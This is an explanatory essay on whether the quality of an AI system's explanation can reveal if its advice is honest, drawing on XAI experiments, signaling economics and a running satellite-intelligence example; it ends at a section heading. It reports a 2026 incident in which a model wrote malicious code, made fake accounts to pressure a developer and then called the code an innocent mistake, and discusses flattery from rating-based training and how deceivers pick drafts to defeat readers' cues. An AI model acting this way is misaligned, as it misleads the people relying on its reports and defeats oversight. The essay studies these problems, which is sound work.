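# Can the quality of an AI's explanation show whether its advice is honest?

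## What counts as an honest explanation and what counts as a good one

An AI explanation is the set of reasons an AI system gives a person along with its advice. Research on these explanations, called explainable AI or XAI, developed around narrow systems that were often reliable but opaque, and it aimed to help people understand and trust them. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, point out that large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, by contrast produce readable reasons for any answer, right or wrong. The person receiving the advice often cannot check the answer and judges the reasons instead. Whether that can work as a test of honesty depends first on what "honest" and "good" mean for an explanation.

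### The missile unit

Suppose an AI system reviews satellite images and radio intercepts for an intelligence analyst. It reports that six vehicles in a forest clearing, which the analyst cannot visit, are a missile unit, and it gives three reasons. The vehicles have the length and axle count of a known launcher. They stand at the spacing that missile crews use. A radio intercept from the night before contains a missile brigade's call sign.

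Four different situations could lie behind that one text:

- **Correct and honest.** The vehicles are launchers, and the system classed them as a missile unit because of the three features it names.
- **Mistaken.** The vehicles are bridge-laying trucks on a similar chassis. The system did rely on the three features, and they pointed the wrong way.
- **Deceptive.** The vehicles are bridge-laying trucks, and the three reasons are in the text because they will convince the analyst otherwise.
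- **Correct advice with false reasons.** The vehicles are launchers, but the intercept does not exist. Or it exists and played no part, because the system simply matched the clearing's coordinates to an old list of missile sites.

A mistaken report and a deceptive one do the same immediate damage, but they recur under different conditions. Honest mistakes recur wherever axle counts and spacing happen to mislead, while deception recurs where somebody gains from it, which in military work probably means the decisions that matter most. Correct advice with false reasons does no immediate damage, but it leaves the analyst believing that the system can recognise launchers by their axles. The analyst may then rely on the system at a clearing that isn't on the list. *The Alien Space of Science*, a 2026 paper on machine-generated research ideas, describes this risk in scientific models, which can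 give correct answers with reasoning that looks principled but had nothing to do with the prediction.

Decoys are an awkward variant because they involve deliberate deception. If the enemy fills the clearing with inflatable launchers, the software's explanation is still only mistaken, because the enemy created the deception before the software processed any images.

Honesty, then, is different from truth. Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward (2026) argue in *Honesty and Its Limits* that a speaker can say something false by honest mistake, or be dishonest without saying anything false. They borrow an example in which John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week. Mary answers that Valentino has been ill for the past two weeks, which is true, but she leaves out that she had a date with him the night before. The missile report could mislead in the same way. All three reasons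 could be true, and the system could leave out that the images also show bridge sections on the trucks.

Deception is harder to define for software than for Mary. On the standard philosophical view, as *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) summarises it, to deceive is to cause a false belief intentionally, and it is unclear what would count as an intention in a language model. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues hold that honesty proper applies only to systems that it makes sense to treat as persons. Researchers who need a workable test tend to define deception by function instead. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) asks whether a system's signals lead the receiver to false beliefs and to actions that benefit the system. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) adds the condition that the algorithm causes someone to accept a false claim but does not itself operate as though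 the claim were true. Suppose the system that made the false report of a missile unit also plans patrol routes. If it sends a patrol straight past the clearing, that is some evidence of deception, whereas if it routes the patrol well clear, the report looks more like a mistake.

Even this test requires knowing how the system treats the claim, which often nobody knows. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) acknowledges that honesty has no operational definition when researchers cannot tell what a model assesses as true.

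We can define deceptive and mistaken explanations broadly by where they came from, without a theory of machine minds. An explanation is deceptive if it exists because it leads the reader to a false belief. A person may have requested it for that purpose, a training process may have kept it for that effect, or the model may have produced it in pursuit of some goal. An explanation is mistaken if it supports wrong advice with no such aim or pressure behind it.

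### A case for the advice, or a report of its cause

The report about the clearing can be read in two ways, since "because" can introduce either a justification, which argues that the advice is right, or an account of what made the system give the advice. Researchers call an explanation faithful when that account is correct.

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), the usual reference for this distinction, separates faithfulness (how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning) from plausibility (how convincing people find it). Its example is a system with a component that learns from human-written explanations and then writes similar ones for decisions made elsewhere in the system. These explanations may be very persuasive, but nothing guarantees that they reflect how the system made the decision. In the paper's worst case, a judge reads a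 plausible but unfaithful explanation of why a model predicts that a defendant will reoffend, and mistakes it for the model's actual reasoning.

An explanation can pass one test and fail the other. If the system matched the clearing to its list of old missile sites but then wrote about axles, spacing and a call sign, all three reasons can be true and together make a decent argument, but the explanation misreports how the system reached its conclusion. If it had written instead that the coordinates appear on a list compiled seven years ago, the explanation would be faithful but a poor argument, since missile units move. An analyst who grades explanations by quality would rate the first one higher and never see that the system had relied on an old list, which should have prompted a second look.

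An explanation can be unfaithful without being dishonest. Human experts often reach a view by hunch and then build the case for it, and a system that openly offers "the best argument for this reading" doesn't mislead anyone about how it works. But readers are misled when they take the argument as a record of how the system reached its answer. Palod and colleagues note that many people read a model's reasoning trace (the step-by-step text it writes before its answer) this way, despite evidence against doing so.

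*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) observes that whoever supplies an explanation may want it to persuade, even if persuasion is not the reader's goal. The analyst wants to know what is in the clearing, while a vendor would like the analyst to accept the report. A well-made justification helps them both if the advice is right, but it helps only the vendor if the advice is wrong.

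### What people call quality

Most lists of what makes an explanation good include some version of the features below. The analyst can judge part of each feature from the text, but the rest depends on facts outside it.

| Feature | What the text alone shows | What takes outside facts |
|---|---|---|
| Logical soundness | Whether the three reasons, if true, would support "missile unit", and whether they contradict each other | Whether the reasons are true |
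| Clarity and expert style | Whether the report is easy to follow and uses the vocabulary of the trade | Whether any expertise lies behind the vocabulary |
| Sourcing | Whether the report cites an image or an intercept | Whether the intercept exists and contains the call sign |
| Completeness | Whether the report considers other readings, such as bridge-laying trucks | Whether it omits something that would change the conclusion |
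| Stated uncertainty | Whether the report gives a figure, such as 80% | Whether such reports turn out right about 80% of the time |
| Displayed reasoning | Whether each step follows from the last | Whether those steps produced the answer |

An argument is logically sound when its conclusion follows from its premises and the premises are true. A reader can check the first condition from the explanation alone, but checking the second may require new data, such as images from another satellite pass.

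A capable writer can supply everything listed in the middle column. This is why *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), a paper on machine-written descriptions of what happens inside language models, argues that a proper check must be able to refute an explanation and must rest on something the explanation cannot shape. Such a check could rest on the intercept database but not on the report's confident tone.

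Readers notice some flaws without help. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) showed participants model reasoning with deliberately added errors and measured how often they missed an error and still reported high agreement or trust. When the model's verdict was wrong, this happened in 14% of cases with a contradiction, 12% with an invented claim and 35% with an omission. When the verdict was right, the figure for omissions was 42%. Omissions would be expected to be harder to catch, since the reader has to notice something that isn't in the text.

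One result suggests that quality and faithfulness may go together. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) had the language model GPT-4o rate explanations on six aspects, including clarity and sufficiency, and compared the ratings with a measure of faithfulness based on intervening inside the models. The two correlated positively, and larger models tended to write better explanations. The sample was small, as the researchers caution, and none of the models had been set up to mislead. The comparison also seems to be mainly between models, so it is more useful to somebody choosing which system to buy than to the analyst with one report about one clearing.

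### Where deceptive explanations come from

The most obvious source of a misleading explanation is a person who wants the reader misled. Masters, Gallagher and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explainable AI*, imagined a shop owner who pays for an AI model that recommends whichever driving route passes the shop. They built several such route advisers and tested them on 50 people. One adviser made no false statements but wrote at length about distance optimisation, topography and traffic-signal timing without giving a reason for its route. It got participants to change their choice more than 43% of the time, compared with 10.7% for an adviser that pushed a self-serving route with no explicit explanation.

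Someone can falsify an explanation without changing the advice. *Deceptive AI Explanations* (2020) altered the output of GradCAM, a tool that marks which parts of an input influenced a neural network's decision. It found in an experiment with 200 participants that the altered explanations could fool people. In the missile case, an intruder could leave the image classifier alone and change only the software that writes the explanation.

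Training can produce deceptive explanations even if nobody intends them. Developers train language models partly on people's ratings, and people give high ratings to what they like. The forum essay *OpenAI’s myopia just keeps causing alignment problems* attributes the flattery of OpenAI's GPT-4o to training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from the company's website. OpenAI had to withdraw an update that made the model too flattering. Similarly, if analysts score each report before anyone knows what was in the clearing, they will give higher scores to more convincing reasons. If an invented call sign convinces them as well as a real one, training on their scores won't discourage the invention, and if it convinces them better, training will encourage it.

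Researchers disagree about whether to call this deception. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, list such flattery among the unintentional sources of misleading explanations. Tekkesinoglu (2026), in *When Explanations Deceive*, describes a grey area between accident and intent, where people knowingly ignore or exploit the limits of an explanation method. A developer who knows that invented detail earns higher ratings, and ships the system anyway, seems to fall into that area. Under the broad definition above, the explanations count as deceptive because training reinforced them for their effect on the reader.

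The remaining possibility is that the model misleads people to achieve some aim, though nobody asked it to lie. Semafor reported that during a 2026 security test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos wrote malicious code, created fake accounts to press a developer to accept it, and then told people that the code was an innocent mistake. The UK AI Security Institute, which had set the model a hacking challenge, describes the actions against real people as unsanctioned. The lie is instructive because it was a deceptive explanation presented as a mistaken one.

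### Detecting error and detecting intent

Much of the evidence about explanations comes from experiments that record whether people accept an AI system's advice. These results are harder to interpret because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice with too little checking, and algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject advice from a machine that one would have accepted from a person. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) recount in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* that earlier research found both too little trust in computers and too much, depending on the circumstances. Either tendency can change how much advice people accept without making them better at choosing which advice to accept.

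Discrimination is the ability to accept good advice and reject bad advice. Suppose the analyst receives ten reports, five of them wrong. Without reasons, the analyst accepts three of the right ones and three of the wrong ones. With reasons, the analyst accepts four of each. Acceptance has risen by a third, but discrimination is unchanged because the analyst still accepts as many wrong reports as right ones.

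Even if people were good at picking out the explanations labelled deceptive, this would not show that they can recognise dishonesty, because most experiments define a deceptive explanation by the answer it defends. Danry and colleagues call an explanation deceptive if it argues that something true is false or that something false is true. In an earlier preprint, they describe how they made these explanations by giving the language model GPT-3 a headline and having it complete the sentence "This is TRUE because..." or "This is FALSE because...", whatever the facts. GPT-3 had no aim of its own, since the researchers supplied the wrong conclusion. A model that had honestly misjudged the headline might have written much the same text.

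This kind of definition also depends entirely on the answer key. One illustration in the preprint lists the statement "The black box in a plane is black" as true, and its example of a deceptive explanation is the reply that black boxes are painted bright orange, which is correct. This may just be a slip in the illustration, but it shows that the label "deceptive" can have little to do with the content of an explanation or the intent behind it.

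Other designs leave the same gap. Jones and colleagues instructed AI advisers to argue for an assigned answer, sometimes right and sometimes wrong, so the "helpful" and "unhelpful" advisers were both advocates for a position they had been given. Palod and colleagues used real errors that a reasoning model had made on hard exam questions, and asked participants whether each answer was correct. Those errors were mistakes rather than deceptions, but the participants' task was essentially the same as in the study by Jones and colleagues. An experiment that scores only the answer will also count correct advice with false reasons as honest.

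To test for intent, researchers would have to keep the error the same and vary whether it was deliberate. They could show analysts fifty reports that all wrongly identify a missile unit, half of them honest mistakes and half written to mislead, and ask which are which. None of these three experiments makes that comparison. Even with much more evidence than a finished explanation, it is hard to judge whether an error was deliberate. Under the coding rules in *Confidently Deceptive* (2026), raters set aside ordinary factual and reasoning errors and compare a model's final output with its settled reasoning, because a contradiction alone does not establish deception. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that after the Claude Mythos incident, the UK researchers were not yet sure when the model had understood that it was acting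 in the real world, or to what extent it had believed the situation was fictional.

An analyst who can catch errors is still much better off than one who can't, since a wrong report about the clearing does harm whether it is a mistake or a lie. But success at catching errors probably overstates success at catching a deceiver. Mistakes don't depend on what the reader will check, whereas someone who wants the analyst to believe a missile unit is there can generate ten sets of reasons, discard the nine that look weak, and send the tenth.

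## When a visible feature of an explanation tells you anything about honesty

A cue is informative only if it appears at different rates in honest and deceptive explanations. If nine in ten explanations of each kind read smoothly, readers can't use smooth prose to tell them apart. A deceiver who can pick the best of many drafts can make a sensible-looking cue useless in this way.

### The likelihood ratio

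Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, shows how far a cue should move the reader. It is simplest in odds:

odds of deception after seeing the cue = odds before × (rate of the cue in deceptive explanations ÷ rate of the cue in honest explanations)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. Suppose that one adviser in ten is deceptive, and that a logical flaw appears in 30% of deceptive explanations and 5% of honest ones. These numbers are invented, but they show how the rule works. The likelihood ratio of a flaw is 30 ÷ 5 = 6, so odds of 1 to 9 become 6 to 9, and the probability of deception rises from 10% to 40%. The same result comes from counting a thousand explanations:

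| | Deceptive | Honest | Share deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw | 30 | 45 | 40% |
| No flaw | 70 | 855 | about 7.6% |
| All | 100 | 900 | 10% |

Finding no flaw lowers the probability of deception only from 10% to about 7.6%, because most deceptive explanations have no flaw either. The likelihood ratio is 70 ÷ 95, or about 0.74. If honest and deceptive advisers produce polished explanations equally often, polish has a ratio of 1 and leaves the probability at 10%. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, calls such evidence neutral because it doesn't change the reader's belief, whatever that belief was.

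The answer also depends on how common deception is. If only one adviser in a hundred is deceptive, the same flaw raises the probability of deception to just under 6%. Honest people also write flawed arguments. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) gave a proof of one of the central theorems about when an interested party's messages are believable. The theorem was right, but Kono and Kandori (2021) showed that the proof contained incorrect statements and supplied a correct one.

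A likelihood ratio above 1 needs explaining, since a deceiver would prefer to look honest. Economists have worked on this problem since the 1970s, and three of their theories identify different things that might stop a deceiver from looking honest.

### Cheap talk

Economists call a message "cheap talk" when the sender loses nothing by sending it and nobody can verify it. In Crawford and Sobel's model, a sender who knows more than the receiver sends a message, and the receiver takes an action that affects them both. An equilibrium is a situation in which neither side could do better by changing its own behaviour. In every equilibrium of the model, the sender divides the range of possible facts into intervals and in effect reveals only which interval contains the truth.

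Suppose the threat from a forest clearing is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and an analyst wants to respond at exactly the true level. The AI system has been tuned so that it does best when the response is 10 points too high. The analyst can't trust an exact figure, because the system would inflate it, but can still rely on a coarser report of "low" for threats below 30 or "high" for threats above. The analyst responds at the middle of the reported range, 15 or 65. When the true threat is 30, the system's preferred response is 40, which is equally far from both, so it gains nothing by using the wrong word for a threat above or below 30. With a bias of 10 points, the analyst can't rely on any finer vocabulary, and with a bias of 25 points or more, even a two-word vocabulary is unreliable.

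Shared interests make a message credible here. A 2024 MIT OpenCourseWare lecture describes the two extremes: if sender and receiver want the same thing, an equilibrium exists in which the sender reveals everything, and if their interests are directly opposed, no equilibrium is worth more to them than babbling.

Text from a language model nearly meets the definition of cheap talk. It isn't entirely free, but Kartik (2003) showed in *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk* that as the cost of misreporting becomes small, his model comes arbitrarily close to the one where talk is free. So if the analyst can check nothing, a well-written explanation deserves only as much trust as the system's aims do, which doesn't help much if the analyst was reading the explanation to learn what those aims are.

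### Costly signals

Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, considered an employer who can't tell productive applicants from unproductive ones before hiring. In his example, some applicants are worth 1 to the employer and the others are worth 2. Schooling doesn't change what anyone is worth, but y units of it cost the less productive applicants y and the more productive ones y/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone with enough schooling and 1 to everyone else.

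Suppose "enough" is 1.5. With schooling, a less productive applicant would be left with 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, which is less than the wage of 1 available without it. A more productive applicant would be left with 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, which is more. Only the productive applicants go to school, so the employer can rely on the diploma even though school taught them nothing useful. Any threshold between 1 and 2 has the same effect. But if schooling cost everyone y/2, everyone would get it at this threshold, and the employer couldn't use the diploma to tell applicants apart. Spence's critical assumption is that the signal costs less for people who have more of the quality the employer wants.

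For explanations, the equivalent condition is that a feature is easier for honest advisers to produce than for deceptive ones. Clear prose, technical vocabulary and a tidy list of reasons don't meet this condition when a language model writes them, because the model can generate an argument for "missile unit" or for "bridge-laying trucks" with equally little effort. A detailed report from a human analyst was probably some evidence of careful work, since people find it hard to invent consistent detail. Readers who judge machine-written reports the same way are relying on a difference in difficulty that has largely disappeared.

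Some features may still be harder for a deceiver to produce. A deceiver has to keep a false story consistent with every record that somebody might consult, while a true story is already consistent with them. But this difficulty arises only if somebody consults the records. Spence also distinguishes signals from what he calls indices, attributes that applicants can't change, such as age. The nearest equivalent for an AI report might be a time stamp that the satellite puts on each image and that the language model can't edit.

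### Facts that someone can verify

Sellers in the third theory can keep quiet but cannot lie, because buyers can later check what they say. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a box that could hold up to 100 apples. If the seller says the box contains at least six, a sensible buyer concludes that it contains exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said "at least seven". If the seller says nothing, the buyer assumes the box is empty. Knowing this, the seller does best to state the exact number. Milgrom reached the same result for a salesman who can conceal data but not misreport it. The buyer assumes the worst about anything missing, so the salesman discloses everything.

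The conclusion depends on the strong assumptions that buyers can easily verify each statement and that sellers expect to be penalized for false ones. Grossman contrasts the apples with a doctor's contribution to the study of ulcers, which a patient might need four years of medical training to understand. The doctor could instead claim to be the world's best ulcer doctor, but "best" is too vague to verify.

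Buyers must also be able to tell that something is missing. In Milgrom's basic model they can, because the buyer can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only some of the facts, and finds an equilibrium where the salesman reports the most favourable ones. An analyst with time for three reasons out of twenty is in the same position as that buyer. All three reasons could be true and still be the ones that best support "missile unit". A suspicious analyst should assume that none of the other seventeen supports that label more strongly, and some may count against it.

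A language model on its own doesn't satisfy these assumptions. It can write false statements, the reader can't see what else it processed, and any penalty would fall on its vendor, if on anyone. People can supply some of the missing conditions. If a report cites an intercept by its number in a database that the model can't edit, someone can check the call sign, so inventing one becomes risky. For cases where quality itself is too hard to verify, Grossman suggests a warranty against some visible failure, such as a car breaking down. A vendor could offer one for an AI adviser, though it would help little where nobody ever learns what was in the clearing.

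### The cost of checking

The economics paper *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes cheap talk and verifiable disclosure as two ends of a continuum. An explanation's place on that continuum depends largely on how hard it is to check. The same sentence about a call sign is close to cheap talk for an analyst without database access, but close to verifiable disclosure for a colleague who can look it up in ten seconds.

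Researchers in explainable AI reached a similar view. By the early 2020s, many experiments had found that explanations didn't stop people accepting wrong advice. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, suspected that in most of these experiments, checking the explanation was about as much work as doing the task. In their five studies, 731 people had to find the one true exit among four in a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw its route highlighted on the maze, and when the suggestion was wrong, the route passed through a wall.

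The highlighted route made no clear difference in small and medium mazes. In the largest mazes, on a 50 by 50 grid, participants who saw it accepted fewer wrong suggestions and solved more mazes correctly. Written directions ("left, up, right") contained the same information but took more work to follow, and people who got them accepted more wrong answers than people who saw the highlighted route. When the researchers coloured the route blue after it crossed a wall, nobody accepted a wrong answer, although only 15 people saw that version. Raising the bonus for a correct maze from 1 cent to 50 cents also reduced blind acceptance, so people seem to check when checking is easy or when a mistake would cost them money.

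*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) generalizes this to the claim that an explanation improves a decision only as far as it helps the person verify the answer. Fok and Weld compare the maze to NP-complete problems in computer science, which are slow to solve but have solutions that are quick to check. They tabulated 29 experimental results and judged that the explanation allowed verification in five. In all five, the person and the AI together did better than either alone. They also did so in three other results, but so did people who saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld sorted the experiments themselves when the outcomes were already known.

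They also argue that for a single decision, verifiability matters more than faithfulness. If the system matched the clearing to an old list, a made-up explanation about axles is unfaithful, but the analyst can still check it by counting the axles. A check can also refute an argument without refuting its conclusion. If the route given as evidence of an exit crosses a wall, the argument fails, but a valid route may still exist.

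Nobody can draw a legal route to a false exit in the maze, so a liar's drawing has to cross a wall somewhere, just as an honest mistake does. A deceiver therefore cannot fake a route that stays within the walls. Few real questions are like this. Bridge-laying trucks can have the same number of axles as a launcher, so an analyst could verify every stated reason and still be wrong about the clearing.

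Later experiments mostly fit Fok and Weld's argument. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, asked 320 people to predict whether a student would pass a course or whether a person's income was above a threshold. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, and most also saw a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. The explanations led people to follow the model more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong, even though they learned after every trial whether they had been right. Their accuracy didn't measurably change. An explanation can't do much to help people verify a prediction like this, because the student's record isn't enough to tell whether the student passed.

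Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, tested the argument more directly by measuring whether a model's justifications help readers tell its right answers from its wrong ones. In a small study using competition-style maths problems, 19 undergraduates judged 84% of answers correctly without a justification and 81% with one. The students could already work out much of the maths themselves, so the justifications could add little.

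For larger comparisons, Zhu and colleagues used language models as readers, whose judgments agreed moderately with the students'. Rewriting justifications in a different style didn't help these readers catch errors, and neither did adding wording that matched the model's actual confidence. Comparing a justification with the model's other attempts at the same problem did help, and so did an external fact-check. Both methods brought in information from outside the original justification. *Is That Clear?* (2026) recounts a similar result from earlier research, in which explanations made users rely on a language model more, while sources helped them reject its wrong answers.

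None of these experiments included an adviser trying to deceive anyone. They support the claim that easy checking helps people catch errors. It should also help against deceivers, but only if the deceiver has no control over the information people use to check the advice.

### How selection wears a cue out

The likelihood ratio of 6 for a logical flaw applies when deceivers send their first draft. But they may be able to spot the same flaws as the reader and write another. If each draft independently has a 30% chance of containing a flaw, a deceiver who writes two drafts and sends a clean one if possible will show a flaw only 9% of the time. If honest advisers still send their first draft, with its 5% rate, a flaw now raises the probability of deception from 10% to about 17%. With three drafts, the deceiver's rate falls to 2.7%, below the honest adviser's, so a flaw becomes a mild sign of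 honesty and lowers the probability of deception to under 6%.

Honest advisers could proofread too. If both sides choose from two drafts, a flaw becomes much stronger evidence of deception, raising its probability to 80%. But 91% of deceptive explanations now contain no flaw, and the reader learns almost nothing from a clean one.

Training on people's ratings can have the same effect even when no one is trying to deceive, and it can do so with any cue, not only logical flaws. Once readers start to rely on a new cue, training on their approval begins to teach the model to supply it, whether the advice is right or wrong. Spence makes a similar point about job applicants, who may go to school because it pays, without thinking of it as a signal.

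Zhu and colleagues found some evidence of this in two small models, which they examined at successive stages of training. One stage, called direct preference optimisation, trains a model to write more like the responses that judges preferred when comparing pairs. For one model, Tulu 3.1-8B, they looked at wrong answers to school arithmetic problems that had fooled the readers when shown without a justification. When the justification was included, readers caught about 72% of these errors before the preference stage and 60% after it. Zhu and colleagues suggest that more fluent writing removed cues that would have exposed the errors.

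This was one of their clearer cases, and their overall score changed little during training. They also compared seven models of different sizes and found that the most accurate tended to score among the lowest for helping readers tell right answers from wrong ones, mainly because these models' errors were harder to catch. This may be partly because a strong model's remaining errors fall on harder questions. Either way, a better model makes fewer mistakes, but readers are less likely to notice the ones it makes.

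Optimisation weakens some cues more than others. If people look up each call sign when scoring the reports, an invented one lowers the score, so training discourages it. The cue stays useful because better writing alone, whether it comes from a deceiver or from training, can't make an invented call sign pass the check.

### Measuring discrimination

All of this concerns how much information a cue contains. Whether people use that information is a separate question, which researchers have measured in different ways. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 studies by Raees and Papangelis (2026), distinguishes between trust (an attitude), reliance (a behaviour) and discrimination.

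People's reported trust in an AI can differ from how often they follow its advice. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023) asked 80 people whether old Eurovision songs had finished first or last, then showed them suggestions from a pretend AI that was right half the time. Half of them also saw plausible explanations that ChatGPT had built around a randomly chosen line of the lyrics. Fewer people followed the AI when they saw these explanations, yet they reported trusting it more. Only 31 participants completed the trust questionnaire, so the result is tentative, but it is a reason not to treat reported trust as a measure of how well people tell good advice from bad.

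A standard measure of discrimination is d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), which comes from signal detection theory, the study of how well people pick out a signal from noise:

d′ = z(share of deceptive explanations rejected) − z(share of honest explanations rejected)

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. A share of 50% becomes 0, 30% becomes about −0.524 and 60% becomes about 0.253. A reader who rejects the same share of deceptive and honest explanations, whether 30% or 90%, has a d′ of zero. A reader who rejects 60% of the deceptive explanations and 30% of the honest ones has a d′ of about 0.253 + 0.524, or 0.78.

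d′ measures how well readers tell deceptive explanations from honest ones, separately from how suspicious they are in general. If that reader became much more suspicious, rejecting 95% of deceptive explanations and about 81% of honest ones, the gap between the two percentages would halve but d′ would stay the same. This is exactly true only if the reader's impressions of honest and deceptive explanations follow bell curves of equal width.

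Even a perfect reader can't tell two cases apart when the evidence is the same in both. Fok and Weld describe two identical loan applications that get the same recommendation, but one borrower repays and the other defaults. Scoring people by the outcome would count the same decision as right in one case and wrong in the other. An analyst facing deception can be in a similar position, since a true report and a false one can look exactly alike.

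d′ also doesn't show how many deceptive explanations get through. Suppose one adviser in ten is deceptive. Out of every thousand explanations, the reader who rejects 60% of deceptive explanations and 30% of honest ones would reject 60 deceptive and 270 honest ones. A reader who rejects an explanation only when it contains a logical flaw would reject 30% of deceptive explanations and 5% of honest ones. This second reader has a higher d′, about 1.12, and rejects only 45 honest explanations, but accepts 70 of the 100 deceptive ones, compared with 40 for the first reader.

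## Whether the reasons support the conclusion: logical flaws and contradictions as warnings

An analyst who can't look up a call sign or visit a clearing can still check whether the reasons lead to the conclusion. Logicians call an argument valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are true. Validity doesn't depend on the facts, so a valid argument can start from a falsehood:

> Only missile units operate six-axle vehicles in this region. The vehicles in the clearing have six axles. So they belong to a missile unit.

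If army engineers in the region drive six-axle bridge-laying trucks, the first premise is false. Still, anyone who accepted both premises would have to accept the conclusion. An invalid argument can have true premises:

> Every launcher of this type has six axles. The vehicles in the clearing have six axles. So they are launchers.

This conclusion doesn't follow, because other vehicles may have six axles too. A reader can spot that gap without knowing anything about military vehicles, but would need to know about the trucks to fault the valid argument.

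Few honest intelligence reports are valid in this strict sense. Axle count, spacing and a call sign make it more likely that a missile unit is present, but they don't guarantee it. In practice, the analyst has to ask the looser questions of whether the reasons bear on the conclusion at all and whether they contradict each other.

### What invalid explanations did to belief

The most direct evidence on this cue comes from the experiments in which GPT-3 argued for right and wrong verdicts on news headlines. In the pilot, reported in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are just as convincing*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2022) asked 128 people to rate 14 headlines before and after reading an explanation. Honest explanations raised a weighted accuracy score from 53% to 84% on true headlines and from 63% to 79% on false ones. Deceptive explanations lowered it to 42% and 26%.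 Averaged over both kinds of headline, honest explanations raised accuracy by about 24 points and deceptive ones lowered it by about 24, consistent with the title's claim. It made no significant difference whether participants thought the explanations came from an AI or a human fact-checker.

Everyone in the pilot saw an explanation, so it couldn't separate the effect of the reasons from the effect of the verdict. The 2025 experiment could. Danry and colleagues had 589 people rate 20 headlines each, from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"). An AI system then gave its verdict, which was wrong about half the time, and participants could revise their ratings. About half of them saw only "This is true" or "This is false", and the rest also saw a reason. The regression in the paper implies these average ratings after the verdict:

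| What the AI gave | True headlines | False headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Right verdict alone | 3.62 | 1.68 |
| Right verdict with explanation | 3.77 | 1.61 |
| Wrong verdict alone | 2.61 | 2.39 |
| Wrong verdict with explanation | 2.36 | 2.64 |

When the paper's regression terms are added up, a deceptive explanation moved belief about a quarter of a point further in the wrong direction on the five-point scale than a bare wrong verdict did, for both true and false headlines. The paper reports this extra effect as β = 0.32 for false headlines and β = −0.72 for true ones, where β is a regression coefficient in points on that scale. Both coefficients were statistically significant, but they overstate the extra effect because they are interaction terms. The 0.32 is the difference between the effect of a deceptive explanation (+0.25) and that of an honest one (−0.07). The −0.72 is the difference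 between true and false headlines in that comparison.

The wrong verdict alone caused most of the harm to people's judgment, but they still rated true headlines slightly above false ones. The extra quarter of a point from a deceptive explanation was enough to make them rate the false ones higher. In a parallel test, Danry and colleagues gave 610 other people trivia statements and found no significant extra effect of deceptive explanations. They suggest that people may not need reasons to accept a verdict on something they have little stake in.

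The researchers also broke each explanation into premises and a conclusion, and called an explanation invalid if its truth had no bearing on the verdict. One invalid explanation defended the false headline that Dick Cheney had been hanged at Guantánamo Bay. It cited a photograph of a dead man described as both in his underwear and wearing black pants.

People believed false headlines less when the deceptive explanation was logically invalid (β = −0.35, p = 0.02). Invalidity had no significant effect for true headlines or trivia. The −0.35 is another interaction term, and the direct difference between valid and invalid deceptive explanations is about 0.23 points. People still believed false headlines considerably more after an invalid deceptive explanation (a rating of about 2.35) than after a valid honest one (1.66). The result rests on only 11 false headlines, four with valid deceptive explanations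 and seven with invalid ones, so it may partly reflect the particular headlines used.

These numbers show that some readers react to bad logic. They can't show whether bad logic is a sign of deception, because the researchers balanced the honest and deceptive sets. GPT-3's output had been uneven, so they discarded explanations at random until the proportion of invalid ones was similar in both. In the final headline set, 14 of the 28 honest explanations and 14 of the 28 deceptive ones were invalid, which is a likelihood ratio of exactly 1. A participant who rejected every invalid explanation would therefore have learned nothing about which ones were honest.

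Readers may not be responding to formal validity. In a post hoc analysis, Danry and colleagues had GPT-4 estimate how strongly the public would see each premise as supporting the verdict. Belief shifted more when that estimate was higher, for both true and false headlines. The estimated believability of the premises had no significant effect. Although the analysis was post hoc and relied on GPT-4's estimates of people's views, it suggests that a deceiver needs reasons that sound relevant more than reasons that are logically valid.

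### Reflective and knowledgeable readers

The cognitive reflection test measures careful thinking with puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong. Participants took three items from it, and their scores made no significant difference to how far deceptive explanations swayed them. Danry and colleagues suggest that people may stop reflecting once a system presented as a fact-checker has given its verdict. Three puzzles are also a coarse measure, so the study could have missed a modest benefit from careful thinking.

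People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a headline did no better. The paper reports that self-rated knowledge was associated with greater belief in false headlines when the explanation was deceptive (β = 0.18, p = 0.02), and suggests overconfidence as the cause. This coefficient also has to be added to the others to get the overall association. Each standard deviation of self-rated knowledge was associated with about 0.16 points less belief in a false headline after a wrong verdict alone, and about 0.05 points less after a deceptive explanation. So people who felt knowledgeable seem to have lost a small advantage rather than become more gullible than everyone else. They also rated their knowledge after seeing the AI's feedback, so a convincing explanation may have made some of them feel well informed.

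### Whether deceptive explanations persuade more than honest ones

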